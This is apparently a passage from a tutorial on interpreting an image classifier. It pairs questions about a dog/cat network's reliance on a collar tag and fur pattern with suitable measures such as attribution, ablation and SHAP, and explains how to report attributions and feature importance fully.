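| Why did this image get this output? | Attribution for that image and output, checked by removing the feature from the image | For a tagged dog, the fur pattern contributes 2 and the tag 4 (all-zero baseline) |
| Is there a shortcut? | Share of labels that change when the suspected feature is added or removed, and accuracy on images where it no longer predicts the class | Adding a tag changes the label of all 40 untagged cats |
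| Which filters can go? | Accuracy, overall and for each class, after zeroing the filters together | Without the tag filter, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% |
| Which cue drives this network's accuracy? | Drop in accuracy when the cue is removed from every image, without retraining | 40 points for the fur pattern, −10 for the tag |
| Which feature moves the score most? | Average size of the change in score, or mean absolute attribution | By SHAP, 1 for the fur pattern and 1.28 for the tag |
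| Does the task require this feature? | Drop in accuracy after retraining without it | 50 points for the fur pattern, 0 for the tag |

The row on filters applies to a network that will be used without further training. If the developers plan to retrain it after deleting filters, they should measure accuracy after retraining instead.

A report of an attribution should identify the image, the output, the features and the baseline. For example, one could write, "Compared with an all-zero baseline, the tag adds 4 to this photograph's dog score and the fur pattern adds 2." A report that averages attributions over many images also needs to identify the images and state whether the average keeps the attributions' signs.

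A report of a feature's importance should state the dataset, the performance measure, how the feature was removed, and whether the network was retrained. "Fur is important" omits all of this. A complete report would be: "Setting the fur filter's output to zero, without retraining, cuts this network's accuracy on the 100 test photographs from 90% to 50%."
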